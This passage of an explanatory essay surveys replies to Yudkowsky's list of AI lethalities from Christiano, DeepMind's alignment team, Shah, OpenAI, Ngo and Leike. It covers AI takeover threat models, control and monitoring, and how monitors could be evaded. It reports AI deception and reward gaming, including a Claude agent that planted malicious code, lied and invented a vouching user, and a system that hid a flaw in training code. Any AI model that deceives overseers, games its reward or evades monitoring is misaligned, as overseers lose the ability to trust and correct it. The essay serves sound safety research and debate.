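| Share of bad proposals that reviewers approve | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Chance that an approved proposal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 50 | 9.5 | 16% |
| 1% | about 10 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.1% | about 1 | 9.5 | 91% |

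If nearly all proposals are bad, reviewers who approve only one in twenty of the bad ones would still approve mostly failures. An honest AI that makes ordinary mistakes would help them by producing more good proposals, while a hostile one would look for the errors they miss.

Christiano would partly rely on having AI systems check one another. Yudkowsky expects such systems to cooperate against people. Christiano replies that developers needn't rely on the systems' incentives, because training can select for a system that raises convincing objections to another's proposals. Kosoy answers that a system might compete properly almost every time and then, at the decisive moment, persuade a human to let it out, after which it would be too late to correct it.

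This worry is strongest if AI becomes good at manipulating people before it becomes good at research. Christiano thinks either could come first but leans toward research, since companies train their systems mainly for research and give them tools for it.

### Reducing risk without a pivotal act

Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that an aligned AI can reduce the danger from an unaligned one by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. Free energy means easy opportunities that nobody has taken yet, so aligned AIs could use it up by securing vulnerable computers or making profitable trades, for example. Many such contributions could lower the risk without any one being decisive.

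He also objects on political grounds that a laboratory with enough power to shut down everyone else's chips could dictate much more than chip policy, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He accuses Yudkowsky of greatly underestimating how strongly they would react. Restricting AI by ordinary political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano gives it a higher probability than Yudkowsky gives to human survival.

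The most detailed reply concerned the free energy. People might not trust even a supposedly aligned AI to take over the security of their nuclear weapons, while an out-of-control AI wouldn't wait for permission. Other defenses could break laws or harm the environment. The commenter gave the example of defending against self-replicating machines by releasing other self-replicating machines across national borders. A careful actor would leave some opportunities unused, and a reckless AI could take them. The objection shows that Christiano's gradual route has gaps, but not that they would be large enough to allow a takeover.

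Kosoy also disliked the term "pivotal act", and preferred to speak of an AI defense system, which leaves open what form the defense takes.

### Objections to one version of a plan

Christiano says Yudkowsky often shows that one way of carrying out an idea fails and then treats the whole idea as hopeless. He argues that to reject a line of research, a critic has to consider all the ways future researchers might make it work, starting with the best existing versions. For example, a developer who trains a model until an interpretability tool stops detecting bad thoughts may only teach the model to hide them. Christiano considers this a strong argument against training on the tool's output, but it doesn't rule out using the tool to decide whether to release the model.

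Christiano adds that Yudkowsky treats future AI and future people unequally, imagining that the AI will find some way to cause trouble but doubting that people will find some way to prevent it. Christiano thinks there are, if anything, more hopes than dangers, because a hostile AI will exist only if people have already failed at much of the work.

Kosoy answered with an argument she attributes to Yudkowsky. If a rocket's designers overlook something important, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to become more fuel-efficient. Unknowns therefore make a narrow target harder to hit. This is persuasive about a first launch. Christiano would have to reply that engineers can run many tests on the ground, so the dispute is again about how much people can learn beforehand.

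Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether people need a written plan. Yudkowsky says surviving worlds have had one for decades, but Christiano doesn't think that's true of most of them. When a commenter asked what the existing plan was, Christiano said there wasn't really one that would work with acceptably high probability and hold up under mildly pessimistic assumptions. He also wouldn't say that anyone had a plan to hold back powerful AI until the holes were fixed, though many people hoped to build enough agreement to delay it for six months to two years if the risks looked serious.

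Kosoy thought this answer showed too little alarm. She compared AI development to a company that offers to set off a supernova near the solar system and direct the blast away from Earth, using a theory that nobody understands. In 2023 she concluded that people should stop advancing AI capabilities and think first.

### Confidence and predictions

Much of the post is about Yudkowsky's certainty. Christiano says Yudkowsky raises many good considerations with fairly clear arguments, then makes assertions much stronger than those arguments support. In particular, Christiano finds Yudkowsky's reasoning about how training generalizes roughly right at many points but too imprecise to rely on over several steps of inference.

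Christiano argues that if twenty years of thinking had given Yudkowsky reliable intuitions, he should make better predictions than other people, and repeats his offer to compete at prediction. He recalls that Yudkowsky wrongly bet against physicists on the existence of the Higgs boson, and expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. He compares the dispute to one between two mathematicians with opposite hunches about a theorem, who may both have good instincts but settle the matter by proof.

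One commenter asked why an expert couldn't have sound intuitions before being able to explain them. Ngo agreed that this was possible, but said such intuitions should still lead to predictions. He had pressed Yudkowsky for some when they debated the previous autumn, and trusted Yudkowsky's intuitions less because Yudkowsky seemed confused about why he cared about predictions. Kosoy largely shared Christiano's complaint, but thought people on Christiano's side were often overconfident in the opposite direction.

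Yudkowsky did respond to one specific point. Christiano had read him as saying that nobody can train powerful systems by imitating human thought, and, after five years of progress in language models, put the chance that this route would be competitive nearer to 50-50. Yudkowsky explained that he meant imitation fails as a way to make AI safe. He said it can produce a powerful system, but in the limit that system will be a planner with its own goals that has worked out how to imitate people. Christiano answered that what matters is whether this happens before or after the system becomes superhuman. He thought existing models planned by imitating people who plan, and asked Yudkowsky to predict when that would change.

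He also disputes the claim in item 41 that nobody else could have written the list. He says ARC's ELK report describes at least ten technical difficulties as serious as the roughly twenty on Yudkowsky's list. About half of the ten are also on Yudkowsky's list, and Christiano thinks the others are more relevant to realistic plans. One of them is that a bad action may have no visible consequences for years, and by then the world may be too complex for people to judge it. Another is that if developers try to get honesty by favoring systems that answer quickly, such a system may run a quick internal search that finds a slow, dishonest way of answering.

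A commenter could not find a list of difficulties in the report. Christiano pointed to the ten in his footnote and explained that the report goes through possible solutions and what is wrong with each. The footnote is a reply to Yudkowsky's boast about authorship, but it is no reason for optimism about the problem itself, since it adds to the known difficulties.

Yudkowsky was more interested in why people hadn't spoken up. When one commenter mentioned having privately written a list of disagreements with him, he asked "Why privately?!" and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did. Some blamed his manner, saying that he had called other people's efforts worthless and that they didn't want to look stupid. Others blamed ordinary reluctance to publish half-formed thoughts. Either way, the lack of earlier replies to MIRI was poor evidence that nobody disagreed.

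### The 20% estimate

When asked about tone, Christiano put the risk of losing control of the universe through misaligned AI at "more like 20% than 99.99%", and he thought extinction was a bit less likely. One reader, who had guessed anywhere from 30% to 90%, was relieved.

Both figures justify urgent work, but at 99.99%, nearly any gamble on a radically different approach looks reasonable because there is almost nothing to lose. At 20%, a reckless attempt to save the world could easily do more harm than good, which helps explain why Christiano objected so strongly to pivotal acts.

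Another commenter suggested that Christiano would sound more like Yudkowsky if he expected powerful AI sooner. Christiano then put the chance of a technological singularity at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The commenter thought that raising the 2030 figure to 50% should lead him to expect faster progress, less competent governments, fewer useful warnings and a much higher risk of doom.

### What Christiano said in November 2026

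The commenter's test came sooner than Christiano's estimates implied. He gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in November, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and reports that he sees meaningful risk even in the next six to twelve months. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the decisions on Earth, and that people can no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he puts the chance within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes that governments will slow development and lower the real figure.

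A week later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies continue without precautions that slow them down. He gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. If a takeover in that year would require superintelligence, the higher estimate implies a risk well above 30% once superintelligence exists, because 10% is 30% of one third.

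Christiano's 2022 estimate of 20% had no deadline and allowed for people responding, while his later coin-flip estimate covers three years and assumes that nobody slows down. The two aren't directly comparable, but a 10% risk in a single year is hard to reconcile with a total of 20%. His estimate has almost certainly risen, though it remains far from 99.99%.

His reasons are mostly ones he already held. His September statement on joining the board gave two: AI is getting better at AI research, which could set off a rapid intelligence explosion, and reinforcement learning teaches models to get as much reward as they can. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese report on the statement, he wrote that recent incidents had shown the second danger was more than theoretical. In Toronto he described an incident in which a Claude agent under evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute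 put malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When the human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied about what it had done and invented another user to vouch for it.

Neither reason depends on a sharp left turn. By 2022 Christiano had already accepted that no fixed reward was safe to maximize and that AI might go from useful to overwhelming in months. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the picture remarkably close to one Christiano might have given in 2016, except for the timing.

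Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano changed his mind partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. This matches his earlier expectation that AI would make superhuman contributions to other fields before it improved itself at extreme speed. The incidents also support his claim that people can learn from failures before the critical try.

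His hope for alignment research has held up less well. AI now does a great deal of research, but he wrote in September that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He told Patel that no single current approach was more than 50% likely to let people control superintelligence. He also said in Toronto that systems can notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior, which is similar to the problem in item 13. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports his conclusion that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the means to slow down later.

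That brings him nearer to what Kosoy and Yudkowsky wanted, partly for a reason that was barely discussed in 2022. He thinks the companies' security is so weak that an adversary could steal their models or methods, and a company that later paused for safety would then lose its lead to the thief. He therefore wants them to stop improving their training algorithms now, while they fix their security, which might take six to twelve months. He wants companies and governments to coordinate on this, the kind of political approach he had preferred to a pivotal act.

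Yudkowsky's position has changed less. In an August 2026 debate, which gustaf (2026) wrote up for LessWrong in *Transcript*, he said he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence. Christiano's remaining hope is that AI systems will find the solution during the intelligence explosion. Humans would then have to judge that solution while the systems offering it were rapidly becoming more capable than humans.

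## What did DeepMind's alignment team think of the arguments?

Two months after Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated all 43 of its items and published the ratings with their comments. They wanted to work out which arguments worried them most and what those arguments meant for their own research. Like Christiano, they spoke only for themselves, and they did not sign individual ratings or comments.

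Each respondent could agree, mostly agree, mostly disagree or disagree with an item, or call it unclear. The published tables sort the eight ratings for each item from agreement to disagreement, so a reader can't tell whether the person who doubted item 15 also doubted item 22. Some respondents used Yudkowsky's text and others used summaries of a sentence or two, although all had read the list at some point.

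| Response | Items |
|---|---|
| Most agreement | 1 (human ability is no ceiling), 2 (an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over), 8 (useful skills extend to unwanted uses), 14 (some problems first appear in dangerous settings), 16 (training on a score doesn't instill that score as a goal), 18 (nothing reliably measures whether an output is aligned), 23 (corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning), 28 (a powerful AI has options people can't foresee), 36 (human weaknesses make containment hard) |
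| Most disagreement | 6 (somebody must perform a pivotal act), 24 (researchers blur two approaches to alignment), 39 (nobody knows how to teach people to notice lethal problems), 42 (a surviving world would already have a plan) |
| Most division | 4 and 5 (the world can't hold back, and weak AI isn't enough), 7 and 9 (a pivotal act requires dangerous power), 13 (some problems appear only above a certain intelligence), 15 (fast gains break many safeguards at once), 17 (nobody can put a chosen property inside a system), 21 (capabilities generalize further than alignment), 22 (intelligence has a simple core and alignment doesn't), 30, 32 and 33 (how far people can check or understand an AI), 35 (several AIs may act as one), 38, 41 and 43 (the state of the field) |

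### Agreement with reservations

The team conceded less in its comments on items 16 and 23 than its ratings suggest, and it left no comments on item 18. The agreement on these three items seems to give MIRI much of what it needs, because the outlook is poor if training on a score doesn't determine a system's goal, nobody can reliably measure alignment, and good planners resist correction.

The only person who commented on item 16 rated it unclear. They strongly agreed that developers don't automatically get a well-aimed system, but thought Yudkowsky's wording "more false than not", because training on most scores does make a system pursue something closer to that score. A hospital system trained on patients' charts will probably aim more at charts than an untrained system would. MIRI can accept this and still worry, since a goal that is close to the score in training may lead to quite different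 results in new situations.

On item 23, one respondent agreed that corrigibility conflicts with consequentialist reasoning but rejected what seemed to be Yudkowsky's view that everything tends toward *pure* consequentialism. People care about outcomes but also keep promises that have become inconvenient. If AI systems can combine the two in the same way, the conflict may be less severe.

Victoria Krakovna, who ran the survey, was more fully persuaded by item 8. In a later interview she compared it to Move 37, with which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players. She doubted that the internet contains many effective plans for disempowering humanity, so she expected an AI would have to come up with one by generalizing, as AlphaGo had. She thought it would be hard to remove a system's ability to find undesirable solutions without also removing the creativity people might want for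 curing cancer.

### One score for two questions

The team acknowledged that it should have collected two scores for each argument, one for whether the argument was true and one for how much it raised the risk of disaster. Respondents often accepted an argument as Yudkowsky stated it but doubted that it made disaster much more likely. Because they could give only one rating, many chose something in the middle. For example, someone who thinks item 13 is true but harmless, because researchers can trigger problems early that would otherwise appear late, and someone who thinks it is probably false but would be alarming if true might both call it unclear.

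The comments partly make up for this. Several respondents who mostly agreed with an item still called it "misleading" and explained what they thought didn't follow.

| Item | What a respondent accepted | What the respondent doubted |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Some problems arise only in dangerous settings | That researchers can't create similar cases beforehand |
| 20 | Human raters make predictable errors | That a system could easily exploit them, if the whole process of oversight is smarter than the system |
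| 26 | Discovering that a system is plotting doesn't produce a safe one | That the discovery would be of little use, since it would transform the debate among companies and governments |
| 27 | Training against a tool that detects bad thoughts can teach a system to hide them | That hiding is the certain result, since training might produce an aligned system |

The same problem affects the items with the most agreement. A high rating for item 14 shows that the team thought it was true, but not that anyone thought it ruled out useful experiments. Krakovna later hoped that someone would rerun the survey with separate scores, and shared a blank spreadsheet for it, but no other group seems to have rerun it.

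### The items behind the sharp left turn

The respondents were most divided over the most distinctive parts of MIRI's argument. Only one person commented on item 10, which is about carrying good behavior from safe conditions to dangerous ones, and that person disagreed with it. They asked why developers should count on generalization instead of "optimizing for what we want on the dangerous distribution". In the laboratory example, this would mean the company kept training its system in the real building, with real suppliers and staff.

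Training in dangerous conditions addresses mistakes that people can survive. If a system orders the wrong reagent or skips a safety check in real use, the company can correct it. The company can't do that after the fatal mistake that item 10 is about, so this kind of training narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

The respondent mostly disagreed with item 12's claim that high intelligence is a drastic shift, because they thought the argument relied on the sharp left turn, "which doesn't seem that likely to me". But item 12 can be true without a sudden jump, because many small steps can still end far from the starting point. The respondent's objection works if developers correct the system at each step, which was also Christiano's position.

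On item 13, one respondent expected some problems to appear early and others late, with differences in degree turning into differences in kind. Another suggested looking for early examples in weaker systems, such as reward tampering. On item 15, one respondent expected both AI development and the world to "get very crazy very fast" once AI reached roughly human level. Another agreed that gains would be fast but said they need not be discontinuous. A third doubted that fast gains were likely but accepted that they would break safeguards if they happened.

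The dispute over item 17 was mainly about tools. Two respondents mostly disagreed with the item because interpretability might let developers check a system's internals. Another agreed, at least for now, because both the tools and the understanding of what it means for a system to have a goal seemed inadequate.

One respondent agreed with item 21. Another mostly agreed, but only "by default", and saw hope in that "generalizing alignment is a surmountable problem for humans". People do carry their values into situations that nobody prepared them for, as a nurse who is kind to patients in one country is usually kind to patients in another. MIRI uses humans to argue the opposite, but it compares training to evolution, while this respondent seems to be thinking of what a person learns in one lifetime, which is closer to how Pope and Byrnes later framed the comparison. The human example offers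 hope only if developers can first give a system good values.

In reply to item 22, one respondent mostly agreed that alignment has no simple core but thought that something like "help this agent" seemed fairly simple. Another thought there might exist a system for which alignment is an attractor. A goal of helping someone is simple because, like the pointer in Kumar's post, it relies on the system's own knowledge of what that person wants. It also shares the pointer's weakness, since "get this agent's approval" is about as simple and may earn the same score in training.

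### Strategy

The respondents disagreed most clearly with MIRI's account of what has to happen. One of them rejected the pivotal act and listed better uses for an AGI, such as explaining the risks, improving regulation, helping people adopt stronger restrictions and speeding up alignment research. This person thought most of the world would side with those who didn't want to build a tremendously ambitious AGI, so a tiny group would not have to save everyone else.

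A reader objected, fairly, that explaining the risks helps only if it eventually stops everyone who could build a dangerous system. But stopping them doesn't require a single act by a single machine, and one comment in the survey was that people could end the dangerous period on a timescale they can follow. In her interview, Krakovna added that deploying an AGI to prevent others from deploying one is itself very dangerous, and that MIRI's framing assumes from the start that nothing else could work.

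The team disagreed about how far people can cooperate. One respondent thought cooperation was very hard and unlikely, but that extreme things can happen in global politics when circumstances are extreme enough. Another thought an agreement among Western AI companies seemed feasible and might be enough, or at least buy time. A reader suggested the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, as a precedent. Another reader replied that those chemicals had never been central to the economy and were easy to replace. The precedent is weak because AI is much more valuable to the companies and governments that would have to give it up.

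On item 24, the respondents agreed that building a system with perfect values and building a correctable one are different projects, but denied that many researchers were confusing the two. Their own work aimed at correctable systems, and they thought developers might overcome the difficulties if they could avoid extreme consequentialism.

Team members were less patient with Yudkowsky's complaints about the field. One called it "wild" to suppose that progress can happen only if someone thinks of all the arguments independently, since every existing research field contradicts that. Another said they had already written many of the arguments on the list that seemed correct, and thought the list added little except shock. Most didn't think survival requires the kind of plan Yudkowsky has in mind.

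One reader thought the team was most likely to be wrong about item 33, on how alien an AI's thinking is. A team member answered that language models probably have some alien concepts but also ordinary ones, because they are so good at human language. If one of the ordinary concepts is "am I deceiving the humans", developers might be able to find it with interpretability tools. For this to work, the AI has to use that concept when it deceives, but the rest of its thinking can be alien.

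### The cruxes and the work that followed

The team reduced its disagreements to a handful of questions, including how powerful a system has to be to save the world, whether capabilities will rise smoothly, and how much more an aligned system will cost than an unaligned one. Krakovna returned to four other questions in a review of the survey more than a year later.

| Question in 2022 | Krakovna's later view |
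|---|---|
| Is global cooperation so hard that it would take an AGI to make it work? | She was somewhat more optimistic, because governance had made progress and more people had endorsed the risks |
| Will developers know how capable their models are? | Researchers had designed some concrete tests, but how well the tests worked remained to be seen |
| Will AI be useful for alignment before it can deceive people skillfully? | Deception seemed to lag a little behind usefulness, though this could change |
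| Is consequentialism a strong attractor, and how hard is it to avoid? | The best language models seemed surprisingly non-consequentialist for their level of ability |

The last answer was the most encouraging, because item 23 matters much less for systems that don't choose everything by its outcome. The lag in deception is harder to count on now, since Christiano described in Toronto a Claude agent that lied.

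The team drew up a program of work from these questions. It included cooperation to avoid unaligned AGI, through limits on computing power, norms about what to publish, and demonstrations of misalignment. The team also wanted to keep systems from becoming ruthless planners, for instance by scoring the steps a system takes instead of the results it achieves. It also planned to measure and control capabilities better, extend interpretability work, and test whether training more capable systems favors those that are harder to interpret. Krakovna wrote in her review that the team was working on basically all of this. She also guessed that the team's ratings would still hold, with perhaps a slight shift toward disagreement.

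### Making the sharp left turn precise

Krakovna said in her interview that the sharp left turn had sounded concerning but vague, and that her colleagues had each understood it differently. Soares had pointed to human evolution without explaining what would happen inside a machine-learning system. The team would have to redirect its research if the turn was likely, so it tried to make the idea more precise. According to Krakovna's index, the first of two posts on this appeared a few hours before the survey on the same day.

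The post divides the threat into three main claims, plus a version of the first that would make the threat worse, and cites the items on the list that support them. Comparing these items with the ratings shows how much of the argument for the threat depended on items that team members disagreed about.

| Claim | Items cited | Ratings in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities generalize to many domains | 22 | Divided |
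| Optionally, they all do so at the same time | 15 | Divided |
| Alignment methods that worked before then fail | 22 and 23 | Divided on 22, mostly agreed on 23 |
| People can't prevent or correct this in time | 4 | Divided |

The team also suggested how a jump might happen even though each skill improves gradually. One missing skill might hold all the others back. For example, a system might steadily get better at chemistry, programming and persuasion without knowing that it is an AI in training. Once it works that out, it could use everything else it knows to plan around its developers. Attempts to limit a system's memory might also fail, because some of what it writes could return to it as input. These mechanisms are only possibilities, but they address Krakovna's complaint that Soares had offered none.

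The second post, in November 2022, assumed that a turn would happen and asked how to survive it. Its most promising plan was to find a system with good goals beforehand and rely on it to keep them. Such a system has a reason to protect its goals, so the developers' tools wouldn't have to keep working during the turn. The system would need to have good goals before it understood its training, because one that understands its training while its goals are still bad has reason to deceive. Developers would therefore watch for signs of deception and restart training if they found any.

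This argument borrows from Christiano's reply to Soares, and the team acknowledged its weak points. People kept many of their values after they acquired language and writing, but perhaps only because evolution kept favoring traits such as the desire for status. The argument also requires that a system can foresee, before it becomes a strong planner, how it might change. The team thought this plausible, since many people who plan badly can still predict that a trip to Las Vegas might make them gamblers.

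One commenter thought the plan missed the main danger, that a system could keep its old goals but those goals would stop producing what people want. An AI whose goal is to report whatever the mechanic will find could keep that goal and still mislead the dealer about a cracked axle that the mechanic will miss. Krakovna replied that a system whose goal was to help people would ask for feedback when its concepts changed. The team also conceded in its replies that the plan assumes the system starts with good goals. Another reader concluded that, if the plan is right, most alignment work comes before the turn, and the turn matters less in choosing what research to do.

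The team's own account of the danger moved the same way, and it changed more than the team's opinion of Soares's scenario. "Clarifying AI X-risk", a post by members of the team dated 1 November 2022, set out a shared threat model. Krakovna later compared the two and treated the sharp left turn as a special case of the shared model. The shared model requires capabilities to generalize far and people to fail to intervene. It doesn't require a sudden jump, every ability arriving together, or alignment methods that are fundamentally unfit for stronger systems. It is enough, for example, that the available interpretability tools fail to notice deceptive reasoning.

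Krakovna doubted the sharp left turn, but in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she still put the chance that AI causes extinction within 15 years at around 10%, mainly through misaligned systems that seek power. She based roughly 60% of her view on conceptual arguments and 40% on experimental examples.

### Google DeepMind's position in 2025 and 2026

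Shah, who now leads AGI safety and alignment at the company, described his views in *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, a 2023 interview. He thought that nobody had a compelling argument that AI built by machine learning would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default. He expected capabilities to improve continuously, without a single point at which everything changes, but fast enough to feel crazy. He did think one conceptual argument was strong, that a correct reward doesn't guarantee a system that pursues it. The survey's respondents had also accepted this part of item 16.

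Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) turned this outlook into a formal plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their co-authors included Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Zachary Kenton, who had worked on the 2022 posts. The plan relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general capabilities won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. They write that if AI went in one step from chatbots to systems that made all human work obsolete, developers would very probably have missed some major problem. They therefore accept much of what MIRI says about such a jump, but doubt that it will happen.

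Continuity lets Shah and colleagues test their methods as systems improve and plan only for the next few steps, but it doesn't guarantee them much time. They think AI might automate research and set off a runaway loop, and their assumption doesn't limit how much progress can happen in a month. Progress could therefore be continuous and still too fast for repairs to keep up, which is the danger described in item 15. They reply that AI may have to take over more of the safety work, which would then depend on whether people can trust that AI.

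The plan has two lines of defense. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. In case that fails, they restrict the model's access and monitor what it does, as they would with an untrustworthy employee. The plan also warns that using a monitor's findings as a training signal may teach a model to hide bad behavior, which is the point of Yudkowsky's item 27. Anyone who expects the first line to fail, as MIRI does, will care most about the second, which has to work against a system that may be smarter than whoever is monitoring it.

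The plan covers AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It defers goal drift and the new risks of superintelligence to future work. Soares wrote about those cases, so the plan mostly leaves his hardest question unanswered. The omission is reasonable if research on the covered systems will teach people how to handle the next ones, which again depends on continuity.

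In an interview recorded in December 2025 and published by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours in June 2026, Shah said he still found no argument that made catastrophic misalignment the default. Developers might accidentally train a model to deceive, he said, but they train on tasks that last a week or a month at most. He thought the model would most naturally learn to cheat for a high score by the end of the week, and that taking over the world is a poor way to do that. He couldn't rule out that such habits would spread to longer-term goals. His argument gets weaker as companies train on longer tasks.

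He declined to debate Yudkowsky's position in detail because he felt that whenever he argued against one part, Yudkowsky would turn out to have really meant another. He accepted the case that misaligned goals are plausible, but didn't see how Yudkowsky got from there to "extremely likely".

Shah is closer to MIRI than many optimists are on two points. The good behavior of current models doesn't reassure him much, because they can't yet do the things that worried him. He also agrees that AI will at some point become strong enough to take over, and that a system might behave well until then, so alignment methods have to generalize past that point. He is hopeful because he thinks the underlying difficulties, such as overseeing systems that reason better than people, appear earlier, which lets researchers start working on them.

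He also thinks an unexpected leap in ability between one model and the next is unlikely, but that a small change late in training could make a model behave much worse. Any safety argument that depends on the model's good character therefore needs to be tested again before release. The 2026 break-ins by Claude models show the limits of such tests, since Anthropic's tests had missed how severe the problem was.

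In a written summary of their interview, Wiblin quotes Shah as expecting the medium-term case for Gemini's safety inside the company to rest on control, the second line of defense. Much of control depends on reading what models write as they reason. Shah argued that today's models have to use this text as working memory on hard enough tasks, and his median guess was that monitoring it would stay useful for another four or five years. Anthropic's interpretability team has since reported that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Models may still need to write out their reasoning on the hardest tasks, but as they improve, fewer dangerous tasks will be that hard for them.

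The team can advise against a release but can't block one. Krakovna said so in reply to a reader of the survey, and Shah said the same three years later, adding that a veto was the wrong way to think about his job. He argued that the main obstacle to a global pause is that people don't agree AI will take over, and that the best remedy is evidence about whether each further step in scaling is safe. He expects that evidence to be reassuring. But if item 14 is right, a system waiting for a chance to take over would also produce reassuring evidence, until the scaling step at which it no longer needed to wait.

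## How did researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic respond?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have answered Yudkowsky's list item by item, as DeepMind's team did. Ngo, then at OpenAI, questioned Soares on LessWrong, and Jan Leike, also at OpenAI, answered one MIRI objection in a December 2022 blog post. The earliest direct reply from Anthropic seems to be a personal essay from January 2023. Both companies also published official strategies that don't mention MIRI but bear on its claims.

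### OpenAI's plan

In *Our approach to alignment research* (24 August 2022), Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out OpenAI's strategy. They knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one was probably very difficult. They proposed instead to build a system aligned just well enough to do alignment research faster and better than people. OpenAI would train models on people's ratings, then train other models to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Eventually models would do most of the research and people would review it.

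The researchers drew their evidence from existing language models. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, to those of a model 100 times larger. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Another model criticized its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws in the summaries.

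The plan also listed limitations, two of which are close to MIRI's objections. Leike and his co-authors expected a "somewhat continuous" transition to AGI, but accepted that after a major discontinuity most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful. They also accepted that the least capable model able to help with alignment might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned. They did not say what OpenAI would do in either case.

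### Ngo's version of the worry

That same month, Ngo tried to explain the danger in machine-learning terms. He described a single neural network that learns to predict data and to act on a computer, with rewards from people and automatic tests, until it matches people at most intellectual tasks.

In the first of Ngo's three phases, the network acquires several kinds of goals because they tend to earn reward. Developers mean to reward some, such as honesty. Others, such as sounding plausible, come from the way people give ratings, and some, such as making money, are useful almost everywhere. In an earlier experiment, people rated a simulated claw on how well it grabbed a ball, and it learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it looked as if it had succeeded. Ngo expects people to catch most such faults at this stage.

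In the second phase, the network understands that it is in training and how its supervisors will react. Wherever the ratings contain mistakes, a network that aims for reward scores higher than an honest one, as the car-inspecting AI did when it learned to predict the mechanic. A network with long-term goals of its own also has reason to score well, so that people trust it and training leaves its goals unchanged. If developers then see less deception, they can't tell whether the network has become more obedient or more careful.

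In the third phase, the network works too fast, or on problems too unfamiliar, for people to supervise it. Ngo expects its goals to spread to larger scales for the same reason its skills do, because it reasons with general concepts. A goal like "understand the world" has no natural stopping point. To the objection that good goals should spread too, he replies that obedience fails because a cleverer system finds ways around it, much as an adult can get a child to agree to eat something poisonous. He argues that a goal such as human well-being also fails, because a system that isn't obedient has no reason to let people fix mistakes in it.

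Ngo keeps MIRI's arguments about wrong inner goals, deception and instrumental convergence. His argument about instrumental convergence resembles Yudkowsky's item 24. He drops the pivotal act, the idea of a single core of intelligence, and the claim that disaster is near-certain. He writes that there are no sharp boundaries between his phases, and he never mentions a sharp left turn. He uses human evolution only as an illustration.

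The third phase is the weakest part of the argument. It depends on which of several equally successful goals a network tends to learn, and Ngo admits this is hard to predict. He thinks unlimited goals are more likely because they are simpler. But developers reward assistants in many settings for finishing a task and stopping, so a network might learn the limit along with the goal. Ngo listed using early AGIs for alignment research among a few "very tentative proposals" for averting the danger.

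### MIRI's challenge

In December 2022, Bensinger wrote up MIRI's response to OpenAI in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. Yudkowsky and Soares strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish a plan, because writing one makes a company put its crucial assumptions in one place. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither had a plan, while Soares guessed that individual staff had partial plans they hadn't agreed on.

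They disagreed with the plan itself, which they described as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". The post doesn't explain why, but they were thinking of writing up their reasons later. They asked readers to write their own criticisms first, to test whether the field could find the flaws without MIRI.

One reader argued that an intelligent system that knows developers are selecting it will behave well whatever its goals are, so they can learn nothing from its good behavior. Another argued that while one version of a model does alignment research, other staff will be building the next. OpenAI would have to delay the next version until the research was done, or be sure that the current one couldn't kill everyone first. This reader saw no procedure for a delay and summed up the plan as "Let's first build an AI to make us smarter, and then try again."

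The second criticism is more practical, because it applies even if the model helps honestly. Someone suggested in reply that the alignment team probably couldn't delay anything, and had to choose between using AI and being left behind when others automated their research.

Readers also asked for MIRI's own plan, and a staff member answered that it didn't have one. MIRI had put everything into its 2017–2020 research and concluded in late 2020 that progress was too slow. The staff member recommended that frontier companies aim for whichever pivotal act was easiest to align. DeepMind and Anthropic both published statements of their approach in March 2023, though Anthropic did not present its statement as an answer to MIRI.

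### Leike's answer

Leike replied in the comments with a link to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, dated 5 December, and added that he didn't expect it to persuade most people there. In one part, he answers an objection he attributes to "MIRI and MIRI-adjacent researchers", that good alignment research requires consequentialist reasoning, so any AI able to do it would be too dangerous to run. Leike thought much weaker systems could clearly help. His example is a program that proves mathematical theorems. People could trust its results because a separate checker verifies each proof. This is a good counterexample to the claim that all useful help is dangerous, but most alignment research has no such checker.

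Much therefore depends on whether people can judge the research themselves. Like Christiano, Leike argues that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. He points to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, where a paper may take over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. In an experiment there, separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree about 63% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right.

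Leike acknowledges that some cases are harder. A malicious AI could hide a flaw in training code by controlling the random numbers the code uses, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers can't safely run the code, rewriting it may be easier than finding the flaw.

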